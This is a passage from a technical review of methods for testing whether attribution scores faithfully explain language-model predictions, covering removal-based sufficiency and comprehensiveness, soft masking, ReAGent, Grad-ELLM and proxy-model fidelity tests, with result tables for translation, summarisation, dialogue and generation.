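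The sorting depends on running the summariser without an article, which it was not trained to do. As a check, Xu and Durrett trained another BART model to write summaries from an empty input. Its top prediction matched the article-less summariser's in 55% of cases. Xu and Durrett consider this high enough, but it leaves some doubt about the sorting of tokens near the boundaries.

They then tested explanations on the context tokens only, keeping the prefix in place throughout. In the four conditions, the model received only a few selected tokens, the article with those tokens masked, only a few selected sentences, or the article without those sentences. Each sentence's score was the average of its tokens' scores. When they selected a token, they also included neighbouring word pieces, so choosing "Bur" brought in the rest of "Burberry".

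The measure was the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the original next token. A loss of 4.61 corresponds to a probability of 0.01, and a loss of 0.92 to a probability of 0.40. Showing the right text should lower the loss and removing it should raise it:

| Selection | Show 16 tokens | Mask 1 token | Mask 16 tokens | Show 1 sentence | Remove 1 sentence | Remove 4 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
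| Nothing shown or removed | 4.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 4.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Random | 3.52 | 1.06 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 1.04 | 1.49 |
| Start of the article | 3.01 | 0.94 | 1.21 | 2.61 | 1.27 | 1.83 |
| Prediction difference | 2.23 | 1.30 | 2.98 | 1.97 | 1.86 | 2.44 |
| Attention, last layer | 2.33 | 1.44 | 3.33 | 1.93 | 1.59 | 2.45 |
| Input × gradient | 2.19 | 1.47 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 1.68 | 2.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.08 | 1.56 | 3.46 | 1.68 | 1.74 | 2.60 |

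Integrated gradients had the best average in all four conditions, in line with the translation results. Prediction difference did worst of the four attribution methods on tokens, although it ranks tokens by the effect of removing them. When a single token is masked, the one it ranks highest should raise the loss at least as much as any other, but the token chosen by integrated gradients raised it more (1.56 against 1.30). The test and the scoring probably masked tokens in slightly different ways.

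Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give conflicting results, as they did for two words in the same summary. For "Cameron", prediction difference ranked "minister" highest. Showing the model only that word raised the probability from 0.01 to 0.90, but masking it left the probability at 0.99, presumably because the article had other clues. For the first part of "Sadiq", the top word was "Khan". Masking it lowered the probability from 0.97 to 0.38, but showing it alone left the probability at 0.01. An evaluator who ran only one of the tests would have rejected one of these explanations.

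Some tokens depend on several parts of the article together. In a report about the cyclist Rachel Atherton, the summary mentions the "UCI", cycling's governing body. The model gave that token a probability of at most 0.16 when it saw any single sentence of the article, but 0.71 when it saw two of them together. Xu and Durrett found that a pair of sentences raised the probability by at least 0.5 over either one alone in 6.0% of cases on XSum and 16.7% on the other dataset. A method that scores sentences one at a time can easily miss such pairs.

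### Dialogue: explaining a human reply

Because a dialogue model's sampled reply is only one of many acceptable ones, Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, explained the reply that a person had given instead. Their method, LERG, estimates how much each word of the message changes the model's confidence in each word of that reply. The more successful of its two versions is a variant of SHAP that uses log-probabilities:

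$$s_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\log p(y_j \mid \tilde{x} \cup \{x_i\}, y_{<j}) - \log p(y_j \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<j})\big]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a random selection of the message's other words. The other version of LERG adapts LIME.

The test uses perplexity, which is the inverse of the average probability per token (the geometric average, to be exact). If a model gives the two words of a reply probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the perplexity is $1/\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.2} = 3.16$. Tuan and colleagues' measure for removal is called a change in perplexity, but their formula gives a ratio:

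$$\text{PPLC}_R = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x_R)}{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}$$

with $x_R$ for the message without its top-ranked words. If removal halves both probabilities in the example, the perplexity doubles to 6.32 and the ratio is 2. For sufficiency, they report the perplexity of the reply when the model sees only the top-ranked words.

The tests used two models fine-tuned on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The SHAP-like version of LERG did 12.8% better than an ordinary Shapley method in the removal test and 5.1% better when only the top words remained. The LIME-like version beat LIME by 2.2% and 3.4% on the same tests. Part of the SHAP-like version's larger advantage may come from the use of perplexity as the measure. Perplexity is calculated from log-probability, and LERG explains changes in log-probability, while the ordinary Shapley method explains changes in probability.

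Surprisingly, with only the words that LERG selected, the two models had lower perplexity than the 12.35 and 11.83 they had with the full messages. Sufficiency, as defined above, was therefore negative, because less text made the models more confident in the human reply. Tuan and colleagues conclude that LERG identifies the relevant words and avoids those that make the model less certain.

Words that made the reply less likely also influenced the model. Suppose a reply has a probability of 0.60 with the full message and 0.75 after the evaluator drops a word that made it less likely. The shortened message scores better than the full one, although it omits a word the model used. Sufficiency therefore rewards a list of the words that favour the output rather than a list of all the influential words. Using the human reply adds to the problem, because the model might never have written it. A perplexity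 of 12.35 means an average probability of only about 0.08 per token.

Tuan and colleagues also asked crowd workers to pick the right reply out of four after seeing only the top 20% of a message's words. One example in the instructions reduced "What would the roses cost me?" to "roses" and "cost", and the right reply gave a price per dozen. Across 200 conversations, with three workers for each, the workers were right 56.0% of the time with LERG's selection, 53.7% with the ordinary Shapley method, 46.4% with LIME, 42.5% with gradients, 36.2% with random words and 34.8% with attention. The test measures how informative the selected words are to a reader, so the results support LERG's plausibility more than its faithfulness.

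### Current open models

Recent studies apply the same two tests to larger models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, from March 2026, calls them disruption and recovery, and credits the underlying criteria to DeYoung and colleagues (2020). Its own attribution method starts from the vector that the model uses to compute the answer token's logit. It passes this vector backwards through the layers, using linear approximations where the network isn't linear, and scores each input token by the dot product of its embedding and the vector that arrives:

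$$s_i = e_i \cdot t^{(0)}$$

This takes one forward and one backward pass. On the question-answering data below, it took 129 seconds in total with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, compared with 5,452 seconds for DePass, a method that splits the model's internal vectors into separate contributions.

The tests replace embeddings with zeros, either for the top-ranked tokens (disruption) or for all the others (recovery), and report the area under each curve. Lower is better for disruption and higher for recovery. The table has the Llama 3.1 results for completing a known fact, for answering a question about a paragraph (SQuAD) and for judging the sentiment of a film review (IMDb):

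| Scores | Facts, disruption | Facts, recovery | Questions, disruption | Questions, recovery | Reviews, disruption | Reviews, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 14.2 | 22.8 | 50.6 | 52.4 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 5.3 | 24.8 | 22.0 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 91.6 |
| Attention, averaged | 6.6 | 25.8 | 17.1 | 89.5 | 79.9 | 91.4 |
| Input × gradient | 12.6 | 21.3 | 34.1 | 63.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
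| Integrated gradients | 9.9 | 24.5 | 17.9 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 92.4 |
| DePass | 9.2 | 25.5 | 19.3 | 78.5 | 85.5 | 69.7 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 5.8 | 33.9 | 17.7 | 92.5 | 69.3 | 99.5 |

Layer-wise Target Propagation has the best recovery on all three tasks and the largest gap between recovery and disruption. Attention does slightly better than it on disruption for facts and questions. Attention did much worse in the translation test, where integrated gradients clearly beat it, so the ranking of methods differs between models and tasks.

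The paper's claim that the new method is consistently the most faithful is slightly overstated. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, DePass had a larger gap than the new method on facts (20.5 against 15.8), and with Llama 2, averaged attention had a larger gap on reviews (31.9 against 26.3).

These numbers need to be compared with a random baseline. Removing random words from a review still leaves an average of 84, so most methods have very little room to show an effect on that task. The gap between recovery and disruption also needs a baseline. A random order should give a gap of about zero, because removing a random third of the words leaves the same kind of text as keeping a random two thirds. The random gap was below 2 on reviews and questions but 8.6 on facts, perhaps because those prompts are so short. Attention rollout had a gap of 2.5 on facts, which is worse than random even though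 it is above zero.

These tasks also have very short outputs. The researchers used only questions with answers of at most two words, and didn't test translation or summarisation. The results update the test for single predictions, but they don't show how well the method would explain a paragraph of generated text.

### When the gaps do the damage

The main objection to removal tests is that the output may change merely because the shortened text is unlike the training data. Amara and colleagues mention a further bias when the evaluator replaces words with a padding token, the filler used to bring texts to equal length. The test then favours methods that pick tokens very different from the filler, since replacing those changes the input more.

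Xu and Durrett's results show how large the effect can be. Masking 16 random tokens raised the loss from 0.92 to 2.89, while removing four random sentences raised it only to 1.49. Four sentences contain far more information than 16 tokens of an article that may run to several hundred, so lost information can't explain the difference. Masking the first 16 tokens of the article raised the loss only to 1.21, so gaps scattered across the text seem to be what disrupts the model. Masking the tokens ranked highest by integrated gradients raised the loss to 3.46, and random masking achieved more than three quarters of that increase. Prediction difference reached 2.98, hardly better than random masking.

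Strange inputs can even make an explanation look better on text that the model handles less well. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested five attribution methods for text classifiers and found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness were often better on data from an unfamiliar domain than on data like the training set. They call this misleading and recommend comparing scores with a random baseline. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how easily people could game removal-based scores such as sufficiency by presenting concrete ways to optimise them.

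Sufficiency and comprehensiveness may still be the best tests of their kind. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) cites evidence that they identify faithful explanations better than other measures. It attributes their problem to removing or keeping tokens entirely, and instead masks tokens in proportion to their scores.

Removing whole sentences is the simplest remedy, because the remaining text is grammatical. In Xu and Durrett's test, integrated gradients raised the loss by 1.68 with four sentences, about three times as much as random selection did. With 16 tokens, the increase was only 1.3 times the random one. Xu and Durrett report that realistic and unrealistic inputs gave similar results. The same method came first on both, but not all the rankings matched. Choosing the start of the article was much worse than choosing random tokens for masking,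 but better than choosing random sentences for removal. Removing sentences is also less precise, because it doesn't show which word in a sentence mattered. A sentence can also refer to something in a missing one, so the remaining text may be grammatical but confusing.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* uses a milder version of this remedy. For questions and reviews, it removes words only from the paragraph or review, to avoid cutting off the sentence just before the answer. For facts, it had to remove words from the sentence that the model was completing, and even the best method's recovery was only 33.9, compared with 92.5 for questions. This may be because the model needs nearly every word of a short sentence, or because a few isolated words no longer look like a sentence to complete. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

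The researchers acknowledge that zeros may be unnatural inputs. To check their method, they compared it with activation patching, which overwrites part of the network's internal activity and measures the effect. The two sets of scores for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 had a correlation of 0.80. But this check covered only attention heads in one task, and it doesn't show that zeroed words are harmless.

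Another remedy is to replace words with something natural. The grammatical replacement used by He and colleagues keeps the sentence structure but can still produce unlikely sentences, such as "The window loses her job". *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses counterfactual generators, which are models that write altered versions of the input. The resulting text stayed within the tested language model's normal range of inputs, and the choice of generator made little difference to which attribution methods did well. Simpler ways of replacing tokens gave conflicting results, and the study concludes that natural inputs matter especially for models that have not been fine-tuned for the task.

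Replacing a word, though, also measures the effect of the new word. If "teacher" becomes "doctor", a large change in the translation might come mostly from adding "doctor" rather than losing "teacher". If "teacher" becomes "tutor", the translation may hardly change, even if the model relied completely on "teacher". Using several replacements for each word, as Jin and colleagues did with their planted records, makes the result less dependent on a single choice.

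Another approach is to retrain the model so that the shortened text resembles its training data. The evaluator removes the top-ranked words from all the training and test examples, trains a new model on them and measures how much worse it performs. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that the result applies to the new model rather than the one in use, and that the new model can learn to rely on other words that carry the same information. If every article that mentions the "prime minister" also names his party, a model trained without the words "prime minister" will learn to use the party's name instead. Its performance then stays high, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that the explanation had picked unimportant words.

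Retraining usually requires a new model for each attribution method and removal level, so comparing five methods at four levels would take twenty new models. This is feasible for a small classifier but hardly for a current language model. Training one model on randomly masked text and using it to test every explanation takes less compute. Vafa and colleagues did this by retraining GPT-2 on texts with missing words. A related test trains a second translation model only on the words that an explanation selects.

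## Masking words in proportion to their scores

Removal tests ignore the sizes of the scores. Suppose one method gives its top two words, "teacher" and "job", scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and another gives the same top two 0.5 and 0.4. An evaluator who removes the top two words gets the same comprehensiveness for both methods. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* proposes a soft test for classifiers that uses every score, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose how many words to remove. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) adapts the test to generated text.

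### Turning scores into probabilities

The soft test treats each attribution score $s_i$, which has to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. To test sufficiency, the evaluator keeps the embedding of input word $i$ with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero:

$$e'_i = m_i\, e_i, \qquad m_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(s_i)$$

A word with a score of 0.9 is kept in nine draws out of ten on average. To test comprehensiveness, the evaluator instead keeps each word with probability $1 - s_i$, so high-scored words are usually masked. *Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) defines the test this way. Zhao and Shan's formula uses a separate draw for each number in the embedding, so a word with a score of 0.7 loses about 30% of its numbers instead of being kept whole 70% of the time.

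The model then predicts the next token from the masked text. The version for classifiers measures how far the probability of one label falls. Zhao and Shan found that this doesn't work well with a language model's large vocabulary, because the drop in the original token's probability was often about as large as the probability itself, whatever the explanation. They therefore compare the probabilities of all tokens before and after masking, using the Hellinger distance:

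$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_{v} \left(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{q_v}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. Finally, the evaluator divides by the effect of blanking the whole input. With $P$ for the original distribution, $P_{\text{keep}}$ and $P_{\text{remove}}$ for the two kinds of masked text, and $P_0$ for an input of zeros,

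$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ H(P, P_0) - H(P, P_{\text{keep}})\big)}{H(P, P_0)} \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H(P, P_{\text{remove}})}{H(P, P_0)}$$

NS and NC stand for normalised sufficiency and normalised comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both, whereas for sufficiency as defined earlier, lower was better.

Suppose a translation model has only "zijn" and "haar" to choose from:

| Input | "zijn" | "haar" | Distance from the original |
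|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| High-scored words mostly kept | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| High-scored words mostly removed | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| All zeros | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Soft-NS is (0.50 − 0.20)/0.50 = 0.60 and Soft-NC is 0.36/0.50 = 0.72. For a longer output, Zhao and Shan calculate both numbers at every fifth generated token and average them.

The evidence that the soft test improves on the hard one comes from classifiers. *Incorporating Attribution Importance* measured how often a real attribution method beat random scores on each test, using five methods and four datasets. For comprehensiveness, this happened in 52.9% of cases with the soft test and 39.4% with the hard one. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. Chance would give 50%, but ties count as failures, which may account for some of the shortfall.

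### ReAGent and its results

Zhao and Shan used the soft test to evaluate their own attribution method, ReAGent, which needs only the model's next-token probabilities. It starts with random scores and improves them over many rounds. In each round it picks 30% of the input tokens at random and replaces them with words predicted by RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill gaps in text. It then measures how far the probability of the target token falls. If the fall is $\Delta p$, each token's running total $\ell_i$ changes by

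$$\ell_i \leftarrow \ell_i \pm \log\frac{1 + \Delta p}{1 - \Delta p}$$

with a plus for the replaced tokens and a minus for the others. A softmax turns the totals into scores that add up to one.

In the prompt about landing in Japan and staying in the capital, one round might replace "Japan" and some other words. If the probability of "Tokyo" then falls from 0.6 to 0.2, $\Delta p$ is 0.4. The score of every replaced token rises by 0.85, and the scores of all other tokens fall by 0.85. An irrelevant word's score also rises if the word is replaced in the same round as "Japan". But each round replaces 30% of the tokens, so when "Japan" is replaced, an irrelevant word is more often left in place, and over time its score falls behind that of "Japan".

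ReAGent stops when replacing the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores still leaves the target among the model's three most likely next tokens. This rule is a sufficiency test, which probably helps ReAGent when the evaluation also measures sufficiency. The final scores are averages over three runs.

Using RoBERTa to choose the replacement words mainly saves time. With the smallest GPT-2 model in the study, ReAGent needed 244 rounds on average with RoBERTa's replacements and 4,041 with random words. Random words led to a higher Soft-NC on all six models and a higher Soft-NS on four of them, so the test doesn't show that natural replacements give more faithful scores.

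The six models had between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, three from the GPT family and three from the OPT family. Zhao and Shan used three datasets. LongRA consists of the prompts with distractors by Vafa and colleagues, such as the one about Japan. TellMeWhy has short stories followed by a question about a character's motives, for example why Joe needed a new backpack. In WikiBio, the model continues a Wikipedia biography after its first two sentences. The table shows the logarithm of each result divided by that of random scores, averaged over the models, so zero means no better than random:

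| Scores | LongRA, NC | TellMeWhy, NC | WikiBio, NC | LongRA, NS | TellMeWhy, NS | WikiBio, NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, averaged | −0.28 | 2.16 | 1.18 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Attention rollout | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.21 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.11 | −0.12 | −0.03 | 0.51 |
| Input × gradient | 1.42 | 1.46 | 0.49 | 0.03 | −0.22 | −0.08 |
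| Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.91 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| ReAGent | 5.40 | 4.50 | 1.98 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

ReAGent has the best result in every column. Zhao and Shan also averaged the results for each model over the datasets, and ReAGent was best in 11 of those 12 comparisons. That makes it best in 17 of 18, although these are the same results averaged in two ways. The individual results are less one-sided. For WikiBio with the smallest GPT-2 model, LIME had a Soft-NC of 3.58 and ReAGent 1.11. Zhao and Shan conclude that no single method is best everywhere.

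They also consider ReAGent insensitive to its settings, but their results cast some doubt on this. They tried seven combinations of settings on LongRA with the same small model, and Soft-NC ranged from 1.48 to 4.01. The main comparison uses the 4.01. With three of the seven combinations, ReAGent would have scored below GradientSHAP's 1.87.

ReAGent's lead on LongRA is also oddly large. If the logarithms are natural, 5.40 means its Soft-NC was about 220 times that of random scores. The random masking probably hardly changed the model's predictions, which would make random scores a very easy baseline to beat.

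On the distractor prompts, Zhao and Shan gave every method the rationale length that greedy search had chosen for each prompt. ReAGent's rationales contained the decisive word in 93% of cases and avoided the distractor in 71%. The figures were 100% and 67% for greedy search, and 94% and 71% for attention averaged over all layers. ReAGent was therefore no better than averaged attention on this test, even though averaged attention has a negative Soft-NC on the same dataset in the table above.

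### Why high average scores win

Huang and Chan noticed that the soft test rewards methods for giving high scores in general. If every score doubles, the evaluator keeps twice as many words in the sufficiency test, so the output stays closer to the original. In the comprehensiveness test, the evaluator removes twice as many words, so the output changes more. Both results improve, although the words' scores relative to each other haven't changed.

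They demonstrated this on IMDb film reviews with a Llama model:

| Scores | Words kept on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
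| Random baseline | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores kept 80 words and beat every established method on Soft-NS. The gradient methods produce sparse maps, with a few high scores and many low ones, so they kept only about 20 words. The number of words kept doesn't fully explain the results, since attention kept nearly as many as integrated gradients and did much worse. But comparing 20 words with 80 can't show which method chose better words.

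The effect of this on ReAGent's results is hard to judge, because the comparison also depends on how Zhao and Shan scaled the scores of the other methods and the random baseline. ReAGent's own scores add up to one, so they average only 0.02 over a 50-token prompt. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, from April 2026, still uses Zhao and Shan's version of the test on the same three datasets.

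### Equalising the share of words kept

Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

The corrected measures are called π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. A power above 1 lowers scores between 0 and 1, and a power below 1 raises them. The words' ranking by score doesn't change, and every score stays between 0 and 1. Multiplying the scores by a constant could produce values above 1, such as 0.45 × 2.5 = 1.125, which can't be probabilities.

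Suppose method A scores four words 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and method B scores the same words 0.45, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Without a correction, the evaluator keeps 3 words on average for A and 0.8 for B. These are the scores after the correction, for two target shares:

| Method and target | Power | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, half the words | 2.56 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 2 |
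| B, half the words | 0.385 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 2 |
| A, a fifth of the words | 7 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.8 |
| B, a fifth of the words | 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The correction makes the two methods almost indistinguishable. This is fair if their scores differ only in scale, but it also removes a difference that a reader of the two maps would notice. The first word originally scores 1.5 times as high as the last on A's map and nine times as high on B's. With a target of one half, the ratios become 2.8 for A and 2.3 for B, so A looks slightly more selective. The corrected test therefore evaluates the ranking of the words and the general shape of the scores, but not their original sizes.

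Scores of exactly zero are a further problem because they stay zero when raised to any positive power. If a method gives zero to 60% of the words, no positive power can raise the share of words kept above 40%.

No single target share is obviously right, so Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and report the area under the resulting curve.

### Corrected results for stories and biographies

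Huang and Chan also propose an attribution method, Grad-ELLM. For each attention layer it combines the value vectors $v_i$ with two kinds of weights:

$$s_i = \max\Big(0,\ \lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

Here $w_c$ is the gradient of the explained token's logit with respect to entry $c$ of the attention layer's output, and $\lambda_i$ is the match between the query and the key of token $i$. Grad-ELLM produces a denser map by rescaling these matches to the range from 0 to 1 instead of applying the usual softmax, which would concentrate the weight on a few tokens. The method took 0.32 seconds per film review with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about as long as reading off the attention weights, while ReAGent took 17.5 seconds.

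In January 2026, Huang and Chan published the following areas for sufficiency on the two text-generation datasets:

| Scores | Llama, TellMeWhy | Llama, WikiBio | Mistral, TellMeWhy | Mistral, WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.283 | 0.175 | 0.335 | 0.402 |
| Value zeroing | 0.162 | 0.106 | 0.190 | 0.218 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.225 | 0.158 | 0.247 | 0.325 |
| Saliency | 0.309 | 0.139 | 0.304 | 0.326 |
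| Input × gradient | 0.299 | 0.149 | 0.308 | 0.345 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.313 | 0.162 | 0.307 | 0.348 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.286 | 0.165 | 0.257 | 0.304 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.308 | 0.194 | 0.368 | 0.438 |

Grad-ELLM had the best result in three of the four columns, and in those three it was the only method to beat random scores. DeepLIFT came first for Llama on TellMeWhy, where most of the gradient methods were slightly better than random.

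The results for comprehensiveness were less favourable to Grad-ELLM:

| Scores | Llama, TellMeWhy | Llama, WikiBio | Mistral, TellMeWhy | Mistral, WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.796 | 1.475 | 0.564 | 0.512 |
| Value zeroing | 0.398 | 2.396 | 0.389 | 0.351 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.684 | 0.571 | 0.426 | 0.410 |
| Saliency | 0.796 | 0.660 | 0.465 | 0.376 |
| Input × gradient | 0.745 | 1.829 | 0.462 | 0.392 |
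| DeepLIFT | 1.034 | 1.007 | 0.467 | 0.391 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.356 | 1.003 | 0.386 | 0.334 |
| Grad-ELLM | 1.322 | 1.059 | 0.531 | 0.477 |

With Mistral, random scores beat every method on both datasets. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral's attention design makes it rely on many words, so damage scattered across them affects it more than losing a few important ones. The result could equally mean that the test doesn't work well on Mistral.

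The Llama results give a clearer reason for caution because they include a value above 1, which means that masking some of the words changed the prediction more than blanking all of them. If blanking every word moves the prediction by only 0.05 and masking some of them moves it by 0.20, the ratio is 4. If nine other cases score 0.50, adding this one raises the average from 0.50 to 0.85. Value zeroing's 2.396 on WikiBio may come from a few such cases, since the same method had the lowest sufficiency on that dataset.

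### What changed in the revision

Huang and Chan revised the paper in May, using 15 masked texts for each target share instead of 3 and including ReAGent among the methods. In the revision, no method dominates on sufficiency. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remain, as in Llama's curves for SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. Below that share, the model probably has too little connected text to make a sensible prediction, whichever words the method chose.

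The comparison in the revision is not entirely even. Huang and Chan ran ReAGent with reduced settings, so the full method might do better. For their own method, Grad-ELLM, they tried adding up 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers and picked the best number for each dataset and model, using the same measures they report. This tuning favours Grad-ELLM over methods that have nothing to tune.

Results for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters look quite different from the January ones. Random scores had the lowest sufficiency on both TellMeWhy (0.45) and WikiBio (0.37). The highest sufficiency came from saliency on TellMeWhy (0.64) and attention on WikiBio (0.54). Attention had the highest comprehensiveness on TellMeWhy (0.48), and Grad-ELLM had the highest on WikiBio (0.61). Averaged over all five datasets, attention had the highest sufficiency, while Grad-ELLM had slightly higher comprehensiveness than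 attention (0.420 against 0.416).

Huang and Chan argue that the corrected test doesn't simply reward dense maps, because random scores are dense and perform poorly. Their argument fits the larger model's sufficiency results but not the January results for Mistral, where random scores did better than most methods.

Another experiment in the revision prevents masking from redistributing attention, the same side effect that value zeroing avoids. Huang and Chan save the attention weights from the original text and reuse them for the masked versions. These are the sufficiency results under this rule:

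| Scores | Llama, TellMeWhy | Llama, WikiBio | Mistral, TellMeWhy | Mistral, WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.400 | 0.480 |
| ReAGent | 0.555 | 0.550 | 0.423 | 0.519 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.625 | 0.624 | 0.469 | 0.583 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.647 | 0.649 | 0.485 | 0.609 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.644 | 0.653 | 0.511 | 0.629 |
| Value zeroing | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.512 | 0.627 |
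| Input × gradient | 0.665 | 0.652 | 0.521 | 0.629 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.668 | 0.654 | 0.520 | 0.628 |
| Saliency | 0.663 | 0.648 | 0.522 | 0.632 |

Every method now beats random scores, but the two that their inventors had found most faithful rank last. Value zeroing, which had the lowest sufficiency in January, is among the best. It may benefit from the masking rule, which resembles how it calculates its scores.

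A removal test gives another ranking. Huang and Chan deleted 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, on the two film-review datasets and a set of yes-or-no questions. Value zeroing came first with Llama and second with Mistral. With Llama, Grad-ELLM did better using ordinary attention weights (0.284) than using its own denser version (0.269). Huang and Chan explain that many words in a dense map have similar scores, so small errors easily change their order. The order matters much more in a removal test than in the soft one.

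Masking in proportion to the scores also produces unnatural inputs. An embedding with 30% of its numbers set to zero isn't the embedding of any real word, and whole-word masking fills the text with zero vectors. Huang and Chan list this as a limitation of their test, and saving the attention weights removes only one of its effects. The Llama results above 1 suggest that the problem is serious, because a model responding only to lost information should not usually change its prediction more when it loses part of the text than when it loses all of it.

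## Training a second translation model on the explanation

Removing or masking words gives a translation model input unlike its training data. An evaluator can avoid this by training a second model on the explanation. If the explanation captured what the first model used, the second model should be able to reproduce the first model's choices from it. Researchers have tried giving the second model only the top-ranked words, and giving it the whole source along with its attribution map.

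### Predicting a choice from a few words

Jierui Li and colleagues ran a translation model over existing sentence pairs with teacher forcing and recorded its most probable next word at every step, whether or not the human translator had used that word. An attribution method then scored the source and prefix words for that choice. The $k$ highest-scored source words and the $k$ highest-scored prefix words form the set $W_k(c_t)$, where $c_t$ is everything the model had read at step $t$. A proxy model $Q$ learns to predict the choice $f(c_t)$ from these words alone. The fidelity of the attribution method, which is another word for its faithfulness, is then

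$$\min_{Q}\ \min_{\theta}\ -\mathbb{E}_{c_t}\big[\log Q\big(f(c_t) \mid W_k(c_t);\, \theta\big)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the proxy's parameters, and lower values are better.

In the Dutch map from the first section, the top source word for "zijn" is "her" (0.21) and the top prefix word is "verliest" (0.18). With $k = 1$, the proxy has to predict "zijn" from these two words. The word "leraar", which probably contributed to the masculine form, has the third-highest score (0.13) and reaches the proxy only when $k$ is at least 2.

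The formula requires the best possible proxy, which nobody can find, so Li and colleagues trained three kinds of network: a feedforward network that receives the words as an unordered collection, a recurrent network that reads them in both directions, and a self-attention network like a small transformer. After training, each proxy predicts the model's choices on held-out sentences, and its score is the perplexity of those choices. The combined score is the lowest of the three.

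For comparison, the researchers also gave the reduced input to the original translation model without training it any further. These are the perplexities for a German–English transformer with $k = 1$:

| Model that reads the selected words | Prediction difference | Gradient length | Attention | Gradient · embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.3 | 193.4 | 196.9 | 13,400 |
| Feedforward proxy | 5.8 | 11.3 | 13.9 | 131.2 |
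| Recurrent proxy | 5.7 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 126.7 |
| Self-attention proxy | 5.5 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 119.5 |
| Combined score | 5.5 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 119.5 |

The original model performs very badly with so few words. Its perplexity for the last method, which the paper calls weighted gradient, is 13,400. Giving all 8,876 tokens in the English vocabulary the same probability would do better, with a perplexity of 8,876. Training removes most of this problem, and the three kinds of proxy agree closely. Weighted gradient and gradient length use the same gradient and differ only in how they reduce it to one number per word, but this alone raises the perplexity from 10.7 for gradient length to 119.5 for weighted gradient.

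### Results on six translation tasks

Li and colleagues repeated the test on three small datasets from the IWSLT translation workshop, with 167,000 to 237,000 sentence pairs each, and three large ones from WMT, with 4.5 to 40.8 million. The evaluator has to compute an explanation for every word of the proxy's training data, so they used a sample of 1 million pairs from each large dataset. In a trial on Chinese–English, doubling the sample made no significant difference. The table shows perplexities for transformers with the self-attention proxy:

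| Task | Prediction difference | Gradient length | Attention | Gradient · embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, small | 5.5 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 119.5 |
| Chinese–English, small | 10.8 | 19.0 | 30.8 | 180.9 |
| French–English, small | 4.6 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 155.4 |
| German–English, large | 5.4 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 197.4 |
| Chinese–English, large | 7.7 | 16.5 | 27.3 | 263.5 |
| French–English, large | 4.1 | 11.8 | 41.1 | 163.7 |

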